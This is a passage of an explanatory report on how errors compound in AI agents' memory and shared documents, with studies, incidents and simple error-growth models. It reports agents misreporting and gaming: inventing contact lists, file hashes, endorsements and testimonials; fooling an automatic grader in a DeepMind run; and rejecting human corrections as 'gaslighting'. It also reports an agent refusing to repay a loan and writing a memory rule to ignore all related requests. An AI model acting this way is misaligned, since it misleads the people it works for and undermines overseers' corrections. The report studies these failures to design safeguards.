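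These figures may be too high, because the students had to list as many examples as they had originally given and may have guessed to fill gaps. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) let people list as few as they liked and also asked them to recall their partner's ideas. People mistakenly credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own, so the confusion does not come simply from wanting credit.

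### Retelling a story

In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett examined how stories change as people retell them. The best-known story he used was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale strange to his readers. In some experiments, the same person wrote the story down several times from memory. In others, each person had to remember the previous person's version. Bergman and Roediger repeated the first kind in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing participants after 15 minutes, a week and, for those they could reach, six months. Participants forgot parts of the story and changed what they kept so that it made more sense to them.

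Repeated compaction is closer to a chain of people, each retelling the previous person's version of a story, than to one person retelling it several times. In Bartlett's experiments, people who retold a story several times could fall back on their memory of the original. A model has no such memory, even if it wrote all the earlier summaries.

More is lost when a list passes along a chain of people than when the same people recall it repeatedly. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two methods using lists of related words, which tend to make people "remember" a word that fits the list but was not on it. For example, after hearing "thread" and "haystack", people may remember "needle". When the same people recalled a list repeatedly, the number of correct words stayed constant. Along a chain, it fell sharply while the number of false words held steady, so false words made up a growing share of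 the list. Suppose a list has nine correct words and one false one, which makes it 10 percent wrong. If only three correct words survive alongside the false one, the list is 25 percent wrong, although nobody has added an error. A summary can likewise become less reliable through omissions alone.

Distortion also depends on the material and the audience. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, a familiar story about a vanishing hitchhiker survived five retellings better than "The War of the Ghosts", and people recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one. But familiarity doesn't always help. Bartlett found that a report of a cricket match changed in much the same way as less familiar texts.

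Bartlett's own reputation shows how a claim can lose its qualifications. Psychologists often credit him with the view that memory is never accurate. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that his account was more qualified, although he made some sweeping statements himself.

### When a copy becomes the source

In 2011 Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic *xkcd*, coined the word "citogenesis" for a loop in which a claim creates its own source. Someone adds an unsourced statement to Wikipedia, a writer copies it into a publication, and an editor then cites the publication in Wikipedia as support. One such loop began with a joke:

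1. *July 2008.* A student adds to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark". He has made the name up.
2. *2010.* The British newspaper *The Telegraph* uses the name in an article. Other newspapers and a book from a university press use it too.
3. *By 2014.* The Wikipedia article cites the *Telegraph* article as its source for the name.
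4. *May 2014.* *The New Yorker* reveals the joke, and Wikipedia's editors remove the name.

The student knew the name was false, but the people who repeated it probably did not. The citation made the error harder to spot, because readers are less likely to doubt a statement that has a source. Only the dates revealed the circular sourcing, since the name had been in Wikipedia for about two years before its supposed source appeared.

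An agent could create such a loop by itself. Suppose the shop agent relies on a false entry in its notes and tells a customer that coffee arrives on Tuesdays, and the customer later writes to ask whether there will be coffee "after Tuesday's delivery". If the agent files this e-mail as evidence of the schedule, the false entry will seem to have outside support.

### How citations made a weak claim look established

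Scientific papers normally cite their sources, but this doesn't prevent the problem. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He collected every English-language paper on the claim in PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 242 papers with 675 citations between them. He then compared ten papers that reported original data.

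| | Supporting the claim | Weakening or refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with original data | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to these ten papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations in the whole network | 636 | 21 |
| Citation paths in the whole network | 220,553 | 28 |

All four supporting papers and two of the six critical papers came from one laboratory. This shows that other researchers favoured the results that supported the claim, rather than simply favouring that laboratory's work.

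A citation path is a chain of citations from one paper to another. If a review cites the four supporting papers and ten later papers cite the review, this creates forty new paths to the same four papers without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. Of all paths, 63 percent passed through a single review, and 95 percent passed through four reviews by one research group.

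Some statements also became more certain as later papers cited them. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about its environment became more certain in much the same way, although Gemini was mostly rewriting its own words.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, so the study shows that the claim was more widely accepted than the evidence justified, not that it was false. He also had to interpret what each paper meant, and a colleague checked only 17 percent of them. But he supported his explanation with a simulation in which papers that endorsed the claim also cited the critical data available at the time. In that simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network, alongside the supporting ones.

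Greenberg also points out that authors seldom cite their negative findings again, perhaps because there is nothing more to say about them. Agents may have the same bias. An agent has something to report when a click fails but usually not when it works, so its memory file can fill up with evidence that the software is broken.

### Copying notes forward in hospitals

Doctors often begin today's note on a patient by copying yesterday's, and an agent does something similar with its memory file. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1 percent of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from notes by the same clinician, and half from notes by other people.

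*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined how copy-paste affects the accuracy of notes in an intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, copied text rose from 42 to 56 percent of the content of notes by resident physicians (doctors in specialist training), while typed or dictated text fell from 18 to 9 percent. The researchers checked the copied passages in 173 notes against test results, medication records and signed orders. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86 percent of the notes had at least one.

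The categories of error roughly match those for agents' records. Omissions made up 61 percent of the errors. Another 28 percent contradicted what had happened, such as a note that a drug was on hold when the patient was still receiving it. The remaining 11 percent were out of date. One note still described a patient as improving and coming off a heart drug after the patient had got worse and was back on it.

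Only the outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This makes sense, since copied text stays the same while the patient's condition changes. Retelling can also introduce errors, because it can change the words even when the facts stay the same. An agent faces both risks, since its memory file carries old lines forward unchanged and compaction rewrites earlier text.

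In the study behind the 86 percent figure, a single reviewer saw only the copied text, so the study can't show whether freshly typed text contained fewer errors. Omissions are also hard to blame on copying, since a doctor can just as easily forget to mention something when typing.

### The comment on the wrong blog

In November 2025, the agents in the AI Village were writing blogs. On 26 November a reader left a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, asking whether its training to follow instructions made it gullible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another agent in the Village, got involved the next morning:

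- *10:29.* Opus 4.5 mentions the comment in the agents' group chat.
- *10:41.* Sonnet 4.5 announces that it will answer the question, which it describes as one the reader asked on its own blog. It adds "As I mentioned earlier", although it was Opus 4.5 that had mentioned it.
- *10:54.* Sonnet 4.5 has searched its four posts without finding the comment. It concludes that the comment does not exist and reports its fourth "false completion" of the day, meaning a task that an agent wrongly believes it has done.
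- *10:57.* Opus 4.5, which really had replied to the comment, begins to worry that it imagined doing so. It checks its blog, misreads the comment display and decides that it never replied. It then replies again.
- *12:01.* After a reader corrects it, Opus 4.5 tells the other agents that it had not hallucinated. By then it has published a blog post about its supposed hallucination.

Sonnet 4.5 mistook another agent's remark for its own, like the students in Brown and Murphy's experiment. It also described the question as "exactly my domain", so it seems to have judged the source by how well the content fit, though it may only have been explaining a mistake it had already made. Johnson and Mitchell note that people confuse sources more often when the sources are similar, and the agents' similar names may have had the same effect. A third agent, Claude Opus 4.1, also took the comment as addressed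 to it and wrote a post in response.

Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake by disowning something it had done. It had little reason to, because Sonnet 4.5 had searched a different blog. Opus 4.5 pointed this out at 10:58 but kept doubting itself. It then published the false account in a post that an agent could later have found and cited as a source, though there is no sign that any did.

This single incident can't show how often agents confuse themselves with one another, but it does show two ways they differ from people. The chat log still held the 10:29 message word for word, under Opus 4.5's name, whereas a person who claims a friend's idea can rarely look up the conversation. Even with the log available, Sonnet 4.5 did not conclude that the comment was on Opus 4.5's blog, although it mentioned in its 10:54 message that Opus 4.5 had reported replying to the comment.

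The other difference puts agents at a disadvantage. Someone who has answered a letter usually remembers something about doing it and can use that memory to weigh a colleague's doubts. Opus 4.5 wrote that it had "no memory of writing" its first reply. When an agent's context contains no record of an action, the agent has no evidence against a confident report that the action never happened.

A written note also gives its reader fewer clues that it is wrong than a memory does. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people on average rate their false memories as less detailed than their true ones, so a vague memory is a reason for caution. A false line in an agent's memory file can be as precise as a true one, and it does not fade. But an operator can delete the line or restore an older copy of the file, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

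### Which human safeguards carry over

Institutions that depend on written records have developed several defences against these errors. Some work better for agents than for people, because a harness can apply them every time.

| Safeguard | How people use it | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the original data | Cite the experiment instead of a review | Yes, if the harness keeps tool results |
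| Check which came first | Compare the date of a source with the date of the claim | Yes, if both have reliable dates |
| Mark copied text | Track where each part of a note came from | Yes, and the harness can do it automatically |
| Ask for independent sources | Find witnesses who have not discussed the event | Partly, since two sessions that read the same memory file are not independent |
| Sign the record | Make the author answer for its contents | Poorly |
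| Ban copying | Require fresh text in every note | Only for some kinds of entry |

Marking copied text does little unless someone uses the marks. The intensive care unit's record system stored the origin of every character, which let the researchers identify copied passages, but the share of copied text in the resident physicians' notes still rose. An agent's harness could use such marks to avoid counting a copied statement as new evidence.

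A signature works because colleagues can question the person who signed, and that person has a reputation to protect. Even so, clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted they sometimes forgot to update text they had copied. An agent's signature provides even less assurance, because a later session has no memory of what the earlier one checked. For important entries, such as a standing rule about payments, a human operator could sign instead.

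Grattan and colleagues cite research in which a ban on copying reduced hospital readmissions, but add that bans have not been a lasting solution. Many clinicians think the convenience of copying outweighs the risk. An operator can enforce a ban on an AI agent more easily than a hospital can on its clinicians, but an agent that could carry nothing forward would have to start again every session.

It makes more sense to ban copying only for facts that change often. In the intensive care unit, the record system inserted recent laboratory results automatically, so doctors did not have to copy them from the previous day. Notes with a larger share of automatically inserted text had fewer outdated statements in their copied passages. This is weak evidence for automatic insertion, partly because more inserted text usually means less copied text. But it would be easy to try in the shop, where the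 harness could look up the current stock and open orders at the start of each session so the agent would not rely on yesterday's figures.

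## How false beliefs spread through documents that agents share

An agent on a team also reads what the other agents write and can copy their mistakes into its own notes. Suppose the shop now has separate agents for purchasing, customers and accounts. The purchasing agent mentions in the group chat that the supplier delivers on Tuesdays. The customer agent saves this in its memory file, and the accounts agent adds it to a shared handbook. A week later the purchasing agent reads the handbook and mistakes its own claim for confirmation from another agent.

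### Four routes between agents

False beliefs spread fastest through group chat. Asterisk reports that the AI Village's harness puts recent chat messages into every agent's prompt, so each agent reads the others' claims without looking for them.

*Private memory* makes the claim last. When a Village agent updates its memory file, it may include things it has only read in the chat. An agent that retracts a claim can post a correction, but it can't edit the other agents' memory files.

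*Shared documents* can reach agents that missed the conversation, provided they open them.

*Copied notes* carry text from one agent's files into another's, often without the author's name or the date.

A shared library can spread information nearly as fast as a chat if agents consult it constantly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a DeepMind run in which a group of agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. This was a working trick rather than a false belief, but it left 34 false results in the record.

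### The list of 93 contacts

In May and June 2025, the Village's agents were organising a public reading of a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and named it "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The file was empty, but anyone who saw its name could conclude that someone had exported a list of 93 contacts.

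The agents also wrote the list into their memories. All four then spent four days searching for it, although several people told them that it had never existed. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is computed from a file's contents, so o3 must have made these up too. An administrator corrected a related belief that the sign-up form had lost some responses. He suspected that one agent had invented this and "then you all recorded it to your memory."

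Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venues, and o3 added some media outlets. By then the agents had a real list, which a later reader could have mistaken for the lost one. AI Village estimates that the episode took more than eight hours of every agent's time and blames sycophantic agreement, meaning the agents went along with o3 too readily. Two days before the event, Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses.

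Not everything an agent produces spreads like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story and e-mailed an image to the other agents, but they ignored it. AI Digest has not worked out why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025 the agents were trying to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents e-mailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, rejecting the tool in separate messages to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tekofsky traces how the agents interpreted these replies.

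| Where | Agent | Claim about Heifer |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Sonnet 4.5 | It declined, but had "read and reviewed our tool" |
| Group chat | Sonnet 4.5 | It declined, but "validated" the tool, which is "social proof" |
| Memory file | Opus 4.1 | It rejected the tool; it also provides social proof |
| E-mails | Sonnet 4.5 | It finds the tool "valuable", and a senior director tested it |
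| E-mails | Haiku 4.5 | It has fully adopted the tool |
| E-mails | Opus 4.1 | It has validated the tool and is deploying it globally |

Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, and the harness showed it both statements at every step. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. But the statements don't strictly contradict each other, since an organisation can turn down a tool it admires, so a check that only looked for contradictions might have passed both. According to Asterisk, the agents also noted in memory that all future outreach should mention the supposed validation, which made repeating the false claim a standing instruction.

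The spread between agents probably explains only part of this. When the same agents later e-mailed journalists about a puzzle game, they invented players and testimonials, typically starting after five to ten e-mails, although no colleague had given them a false claim to start from. Sonnet 4.5's message gave the agents something to exaggerate, but they might have exaggerated without it. Across both campaigns they attempted about 300 e-mails, but only a few dozen reached anyone because they had also invented most of the addresses.

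### When agents record a correction as a denial

Asterisk also describes an incident in which agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. They had logs of their search and discussions, but these showed only that they had searched. As in citogenesis, the agents had produced the evidence themselves by acting on the claim that the document existed.

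An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 later included the incident in a history of the Village, describing it as the moment when agents learned that people in authority could deny "their shared reality" and decided to trust their collective experience instead. Asterisk doesn't date the incident, which may be the search for the 93 contacts described differently. It also doesn't report that anyone acted on the history. But the entry could do more harm than a false claim about one document, because it gives later readers a reason to reject human corrections in general.

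Something similar happened on a smaller scale in a game with hidden saboteurs. The agents voted out a colleague after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, and the agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand. One of them then recorded in its memory that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### A label for pressure

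In August 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the goal of earning as much play money (mana) as possible on the prediction market Manifold. It borrowed 5,000 mana, promised to repay it and then refused. The most detailed account is *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* by floomf2653, an outside observer who links to the Village's recordings and warns that the times are approximate.

- *6 August, 11:51.* Opus 4.6 considers selling its holdings, even at a loss, because the loan is due the next day.
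- *13:55.* Someone breaks into its Manifold account and sends most of its mana away.
- *14:24.* Claude Opus 4.5 passes on a user's request that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message.
- *15:24.* GLM-5.2, the agent responsible for the other agents' well-being, warns in the chat of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign".
- *15:57.* Opus 4.6 rewrites an instruction in its memory file about ignoring spam. The line now reads "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".
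- *7 August, 9:42.* Opus 4.5 finds an earlier message of its own about paying the lender. It does not remember sending it, and suspects that someone has hacked its account.
- *12:07.* Opus 4.6 declares that it will not pay, even if someone gives it the full amount.

The new line in Opus 4.6's memory applied to much more than spam. An ordinary reminder from a lender also counts as pressure about a loan, so the agent now had an instruction to ignore legitimate requests along with malicious ones.

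The observer argues that GLM-5.2's label led to the refusal. The timing fits, since before the theft Opus 4.6 was still looking for ways to raise the money. But Opus 4.6 said it refused because repaying would contradict its goal of earning mana. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a model-written profile, it also bet against its own repayment, so it stood to gain from refusing. The profile confirms the loan, the theft and the refusal but does not mention the label. Some suspicion was also reasonable, because a real theft had taken place that afternoon.

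The evidence about the supposed hacking is clearer. Opus 4.5 had sent a user the request for payment but never told that user about Opus 4.6's refusal, although it told two others. By the next day, the agents had adopted the story of the pressure campaign. The conversation with that user contained only the request, which didn't fit the story, and Opus 4.5 trusted the story over its own message. GLM-5.2 accepted the hacking theory because it matched a pattern it was already tracking, and three agents included the episode in a draft post as the 66th instance of that pattern.

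The agents' draft also praised Manifold users for restoring Opus 4.6's balance, one with 5,000 mana and dozens of others with ten each. The agents had first classified these payments as pressure. All of these users were asking Opus 4.6 to repay the loan, and the ten-mana payments were the fee Manifold charges to send a message.

### Experiments on false agreement

We can't tell from these cases how much the agents' agreement mattered, because nobody reran them with an agent working alone. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models under controlled conditions in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, a study of the Mandela effect, in which a group shares a false memory. The effect is named after the widespread mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, died in prison in the 1980s.

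The researchers used 4,838 multiple-choice questions. They first had each model answer alone, then showed it a conversation in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. In some conversations, these agents had no assigned roles. In others, one agent introduced the error, a second invented supporting details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before giving in. The model then answered again, either immediately or in a new conversation with only a summary of the discussion.

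The main measure was the share of correct answers that a model lost:

σ = |wrong after the discussion ∩ right alone| / |right alone|

| Model | No roles, asked immediately (%) | No roles, asked after a summary (%) | Assigned roles, asked immediately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 | 34.4 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
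| Llama3.1-8B | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0 | 47.7 | 68.7 |

This section omits the fourth condition, with assigned roles and a summary, because its results are inconsistent. GPT-5 was wrong on 17.6 percent of the questions when working alone and reportedly lost only 1.7 percent of its correct answers. Its total error rate could therefore have been at most about 19 percent, but the paper gives 39.3 percent.

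In the groups without roles, 12 of the 13 models lost fewer correct answers when they were given only a summary. So writing a false claim down did not generally make it more persuasive. This may be because the models had learned the right answers in training and could fall back on them when the arguments were no longer shown. An agent reading a claim about a contact list cannot do this, because its training did not cover the list's contents.

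Xu and colleagues varied the group size for two of the models and found that larger groups were not always more persuasive. Without roles, the effect grew up to about seven members and then levelled off. With roles, it peaked at six, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they did alone. The researchers suspect that the models treated so much coordinated agreement as a reason for doubt.

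#### What reduced the effect

One remedy was to instruct the model to answer from its own knowledge first and justify any departure from that answer. With GPT-4o, this cut the share of lost answers in groups without roles from 46.0 to 17.8 percent. An instruction to examine the other agents' persuasion tactics cut the share to 26.5 percent.

Training also made models better at resisting false claims, but it could make them reject correct answers too. Llama3.1-8B abandoned 99.5 percent of its correct answers when the group with roles argued against them. After training on examples of resisting false claims, it abandoned 18.2 percent. However, when the group argued for the correct answer, the trained model gave wrong answers to 38.5 percent of the questions it had previously got right. Adding examples in which the group was right reduced that figure to 1.1 percent, while the share of correct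 answers abandoned for false claims rose only slightly, to 21.5 percent.

For a long-running team, the first remedy helps only with things the model already knows. The model doesn't already know whether a file exists or a customer has paid, so the agent has to check. Checking early also helps. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in simulated populations of agents, preventing a belief was easier than dislodging it once it was established.

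### Why three copies are not three reports

Suppose the customer agent in the shop starts out thinking it unlikely that the supplier has a fixed Tuesday round, and puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. It also assumes that a colleague's report of such a round is four times as likely if the round exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. After n of them,

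odds = (1/4) × 4ⁿ

Three independent reports give odds of (1/4) × 64 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent, which is enough to plan deliveries around.

Now suppose that only the purchasing agent had any evidence, and the other two agents based their reports on its chat message. The first report still multiplies the odds by 4. Each copy multiplies them by 1, because the other agents would have repeated the message whether or not it was true. The odds are now (1/4) × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or 1 to 1. An agent that counts all three reports as independent will be 94 percent sure of something it should consider 50 percent likely.

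The wording doesn't reveal which situation the agent is in. Two agents that each check the supplier's order page may write identical sentences, and an agent that copies a claim may rephrase it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, puts the condition for a worthless extra report as

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown fact, R is the set of reports already in hand, and Z is the new report. The expression means that someone who has R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. Bara shows that no method that uses only the reports can always detect this, because the same texts can have different origins.

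In Bara's experiments, language-model agents extracted figures from synthetic documents, and a simple method combined their reports as if the reports were independent. With one report from a document, the method's range contained the true value 94.0 percent of the time. With 32 reports from the same document, it did so only 26.3 percent of the time. The extra reports made the range narrower but not more accurate. The agents' errors were strongly correlated (0.72), so they tended to repeat each other's misreadings, although rereading a document can correct an occasional slip.

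Telling models that reports are copies of one another helps some models more than others. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models several reports of the same claim, with a note that all were reprints of one wire story. One model, Flash, accepted 79 percent of the false claims when given three identical reports and 20 percent when given ten. When the wording of the reports differed, Flash disregarded the note and accepted 97 percent. The note barely affected two smaller models.

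#### Two agents with the same weak proof

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, observed this kind of mistake in February 2026 among agents that had their own e-mail accounts and shared a server on Discord, a group-chat service. A researcher e-mailed two of the agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and e-mail accounts.

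Both agents correctly recognised the e-mail as a trick, but they confirmed this by asking the owner on Discord, where he assured them that he was still himself. An impostor in control of the account would have written the same thing. One agent called it "good redundancy" that the other had also caught the trick, but both had relied on the same account, so the second opinion added no protection. Shapira and colleagues note that neither agent seriously considered that the warning might be genuine.

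### When agents correct each other

Reading each other's work also helps agents find errors. During preparations for the 2025 event, people in the chat urged the agents to vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. Tekofsky recounts that o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 then looked them up and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. Even GLM-5.2, the source of the pressure label, often checked facts carefully. According to AI Digest's *GLM-5.2*, it caught a wrong crisis hotline number and regularly retracted its own mistakes.

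Shared information can also improve results directly. In a contest to play as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games. The agents that switched scored higher than they would have alone. In reruns without a chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first.

A correction made in chat may not last beyond the session, though. In *Agents of Chaos*, Mira moved a file at a researcher's request, while Doug refused and warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira thanked Doug and said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers could not find this policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have remembered it in later sessions.

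Agents can also talk each other out of a true belief. In the saboteur game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing private memory with public chat. Some of the other agents could not find the message, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

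Many shared documents have little effect. Asterisk reports that the Village's agents write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, and compile histories that nobody reads. It cites the TerraLingua study, in which agents in a simulated world could leave texts behind. These texts stabilised what the agents knew only when later agents read and reworked them. An operator worried about false beliefs should therefore look first at the chat and the memory files, which the harness shows to agents automatically, and at the few documents that agents use.

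### Who writes, who checks and what readers see

The simplest restriction is to stop agents from writing to shared memory, but this can lose a lot of useful information. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents shared everything they wrote. Switching off their write access removed most of what agents from one group of closed models contributed and prevented at most one false entry. False claims also got past admission rules based on agreement between sources, consistency with existing entries, or the authority of the source.

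Operators can instead let every agent propose entries but only one agent add them. The Village worked this way in November 2026, when its agents compiled a shared census. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, the agent of that name had sole permission to merge one set of changes. When the system rejected its attempt, it stopped and handed over the log. A report it wrote was also rejected for lacking exact evidence. Having a single gatekeeper slows the work, and the gatekeeper can let its own mistakes through.

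The checker should be able to see more than the shared notes. In AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra*, one reviewer of the census queried the original websites again and found ten posts attributed to the wrong agents. It could not have found these errors by comparing the census with notes based on it. Using a different model as the checker may also help, since copies of the same model tend to misread a source in the same way.

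Readers need to know where an entry came from, but a link to the source is not enough. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents drew false conclusions from true fragments of evidence. A judge model accepted more than half of the resulting rumours even when it could consult the original material. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. In the Heifer case, such a record would have separated the charity's two rejections from Sonnet 4.5's inference that a reply amounts to a review.

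AI Village explains that its agents can ask another model about a past period, and that model reads the full chat transcript and writes an answer. This later helped Opus 4.6 recover the loan dispute from the Village's history, and it openly described its promise and its refusal. But a chat transcript is good evidence only of what the agents wrote to each other. In the case of the missing document, the transcript would have contained a whole day of messages about a document that did not exist.

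## How to estimate the build-up of errors and when to check

Nobody who runs an agent for months can check every note, chat message and shared document against the facts. How often checking is worth the effort depends on how fast false entries build up, which a short calculation can roughly estimate.

### When errors compound

People often use "compounding" for several things that can happen to a false entry, such as the shop agent's "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays."

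- *It persists.* The line is still in the memory file a month later.
- *The agent uses it.* Coffee runs low on Thursday and the agent waits until Monday to order.
- *It produces further errors.* Because of the line, the agent writes "Place coffee orders on Mondays."
- *False entries multiply.* They produce new ones faster than anyone removes them.

Errors compound only when they multiply in this way. An error that doesn't compound can still be serious. For example, one wrong account number may do more damage than a dozen false notes about coffee.

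An error can also persist in an agent's memory without appearing in its output. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) planted errors in simulated conversations and kept only the conversations in which the error had reached the model's memory. On the next turn, the planted error made a small Qwen model's ordinary answers 58 percentage points more likely to contain it. After twelve turns the difference was only 4 points, mostly because the conversation had moved on to other subjects or the memory had been rewritten. In a second memory design that stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory far longer. An operator who reads only the agent's output could therefore miss an error that is still in memory.

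### A simple model

Suppose an agent writes W entries a day and a share e of them are false. Each day, someone corrects each existing false entry with probability c, and each one gives rise to r new ones on average. The share e covers only fresh mistakes, so that no error counts twice. If there are F false entries today, the expected number tomorrow is

F(next) = F(1 − c + r) + eW

The number settles when F(next) equals F. Then F(c − r) = eW, which gives a steady level of

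F = eW / (c − r)

The number of false entries settles at this level only if c is greater than r. If they are equal, the number rises by eW every day, and if r is greater, the daily rise itself keeps growing. A false entry lasts 1/c days on average and produces r/c others in that time, so errors compound when each one produces, on average, more than one other before somebody corrects it.

The numbers below are illustrative. The agent starts with no errors and writes 20 entries a day. If 2 percent are false, it adds an average of 0.4 new errors a day.

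| c | r | False entries after 30 days | After 90 days | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 16 | 99 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

After ten days, the first two agents have about three and four false entries respectively, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short trial. If more careful writing halved e, the second agent would have half as many errors at every date, but they would still multiply. Raising c to 0.25 on day 30 would reduce its false entries from 16 to about 6 within ten days, and eventually to about 3.

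Other papers use similar equations. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models errors passed along a chain of agents as a process that settles if the absolute value of its coefficient is below 1. The corresponding coefficient in this report is 1 − c + r. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a memory with a fixed number of slots, in which new content replaces old. If a clean slot becomes false with probability at most γ per step, and a false one becomes clean with probability at least λ, the long-run share of false slots is at most γ/(γ + λ). With γ = 0.02 and λ = 0.10, this upper bound is about 17 percent. The number of false entries in that model can't grow without limit because it can't exceed the number of slots.

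### How often to check

The best interval between checks is easiest to derive if nobody corrects anything between checks, errors don't reproduce, and each check catches everything (r = c = 0 in between). Let K be the cost of a full check, h the daily cost of one false entry, and a = eW the number of new false entries a day. Over an interval of T days, the number climbs from zero to aT, so it averages aT/2. The total cost per day is

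K/T + haT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2K / (ha))

Shops use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. With K = $8, h = $1 and a = 0.4, the best interval is the square root of 40, or about six days, and the total cost is $2.53 a day. Checking daily would cost $8.20 a day, and checking every 30 days would cost $6.27. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. The best checking frequency grows with the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes four times as many errors needs checks only twice as often.

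If each false entry also produces 0.12 new ones a day between checks, the best interval shortens to about five days. An imperfect check has a larger effect. If the check catches a random half of the errors each time, the best interval is under four days and the total cost rises to about $4.40 a day. Checking more often won't find errors that the check misses every time.

Checking only the notes may also leave copies of an error elsewhere. When Xiao and colleagues restored a correct memory but left the conversation unchanged, the remaining effect of the planted error fell by 70 percent. Restoring both reduced it by 98 percent.

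### How caveats disappear

Compaction can drop a caveat, such as "regular schedule not confirmed" in the note about the Tuesday delivery. If each compaction keeps the caveat with probability p, it survives n compactions with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 10,

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A summarizer that keeps a caveat nine times out of ten will probably have lost it after ten rounds. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping it through all ten, the summarizer would have to keep it about 99 percent of the time in each round.

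A constant survival rate is a simplification. About a fifth of the unsupported decisions and open tasks in Min and Chen's summaries survived one rewriting. At a constant rate, less than 1 percent would have survived three, but 5.3 percent did. Entries that survived one rewriting were evidently more likely to survive the next. Supported entries disappeared almost as quickly at first, with 22.6 percent left after one rewriting, so an entry's disappearance does not show that the model identified it as false.

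### Estimating the quantities from logs

An operator who keeps daily copies of the memory files and a full log can estimate each quantity in the model.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| W | Compare each day's files with the previous day's and count the new entries | Counting reworded old entries as new |
| e | Check a random sample of new entries against the world, leaving out errors that came from older entries | Treating unsupported entries as false |
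| c | Follow known false entries and count how many disappear or become correct each day | Overlooking errors that come back |
| r | Count the new false entries that existing ones cause, per existing one per day | Blaming every false entry that was in view |
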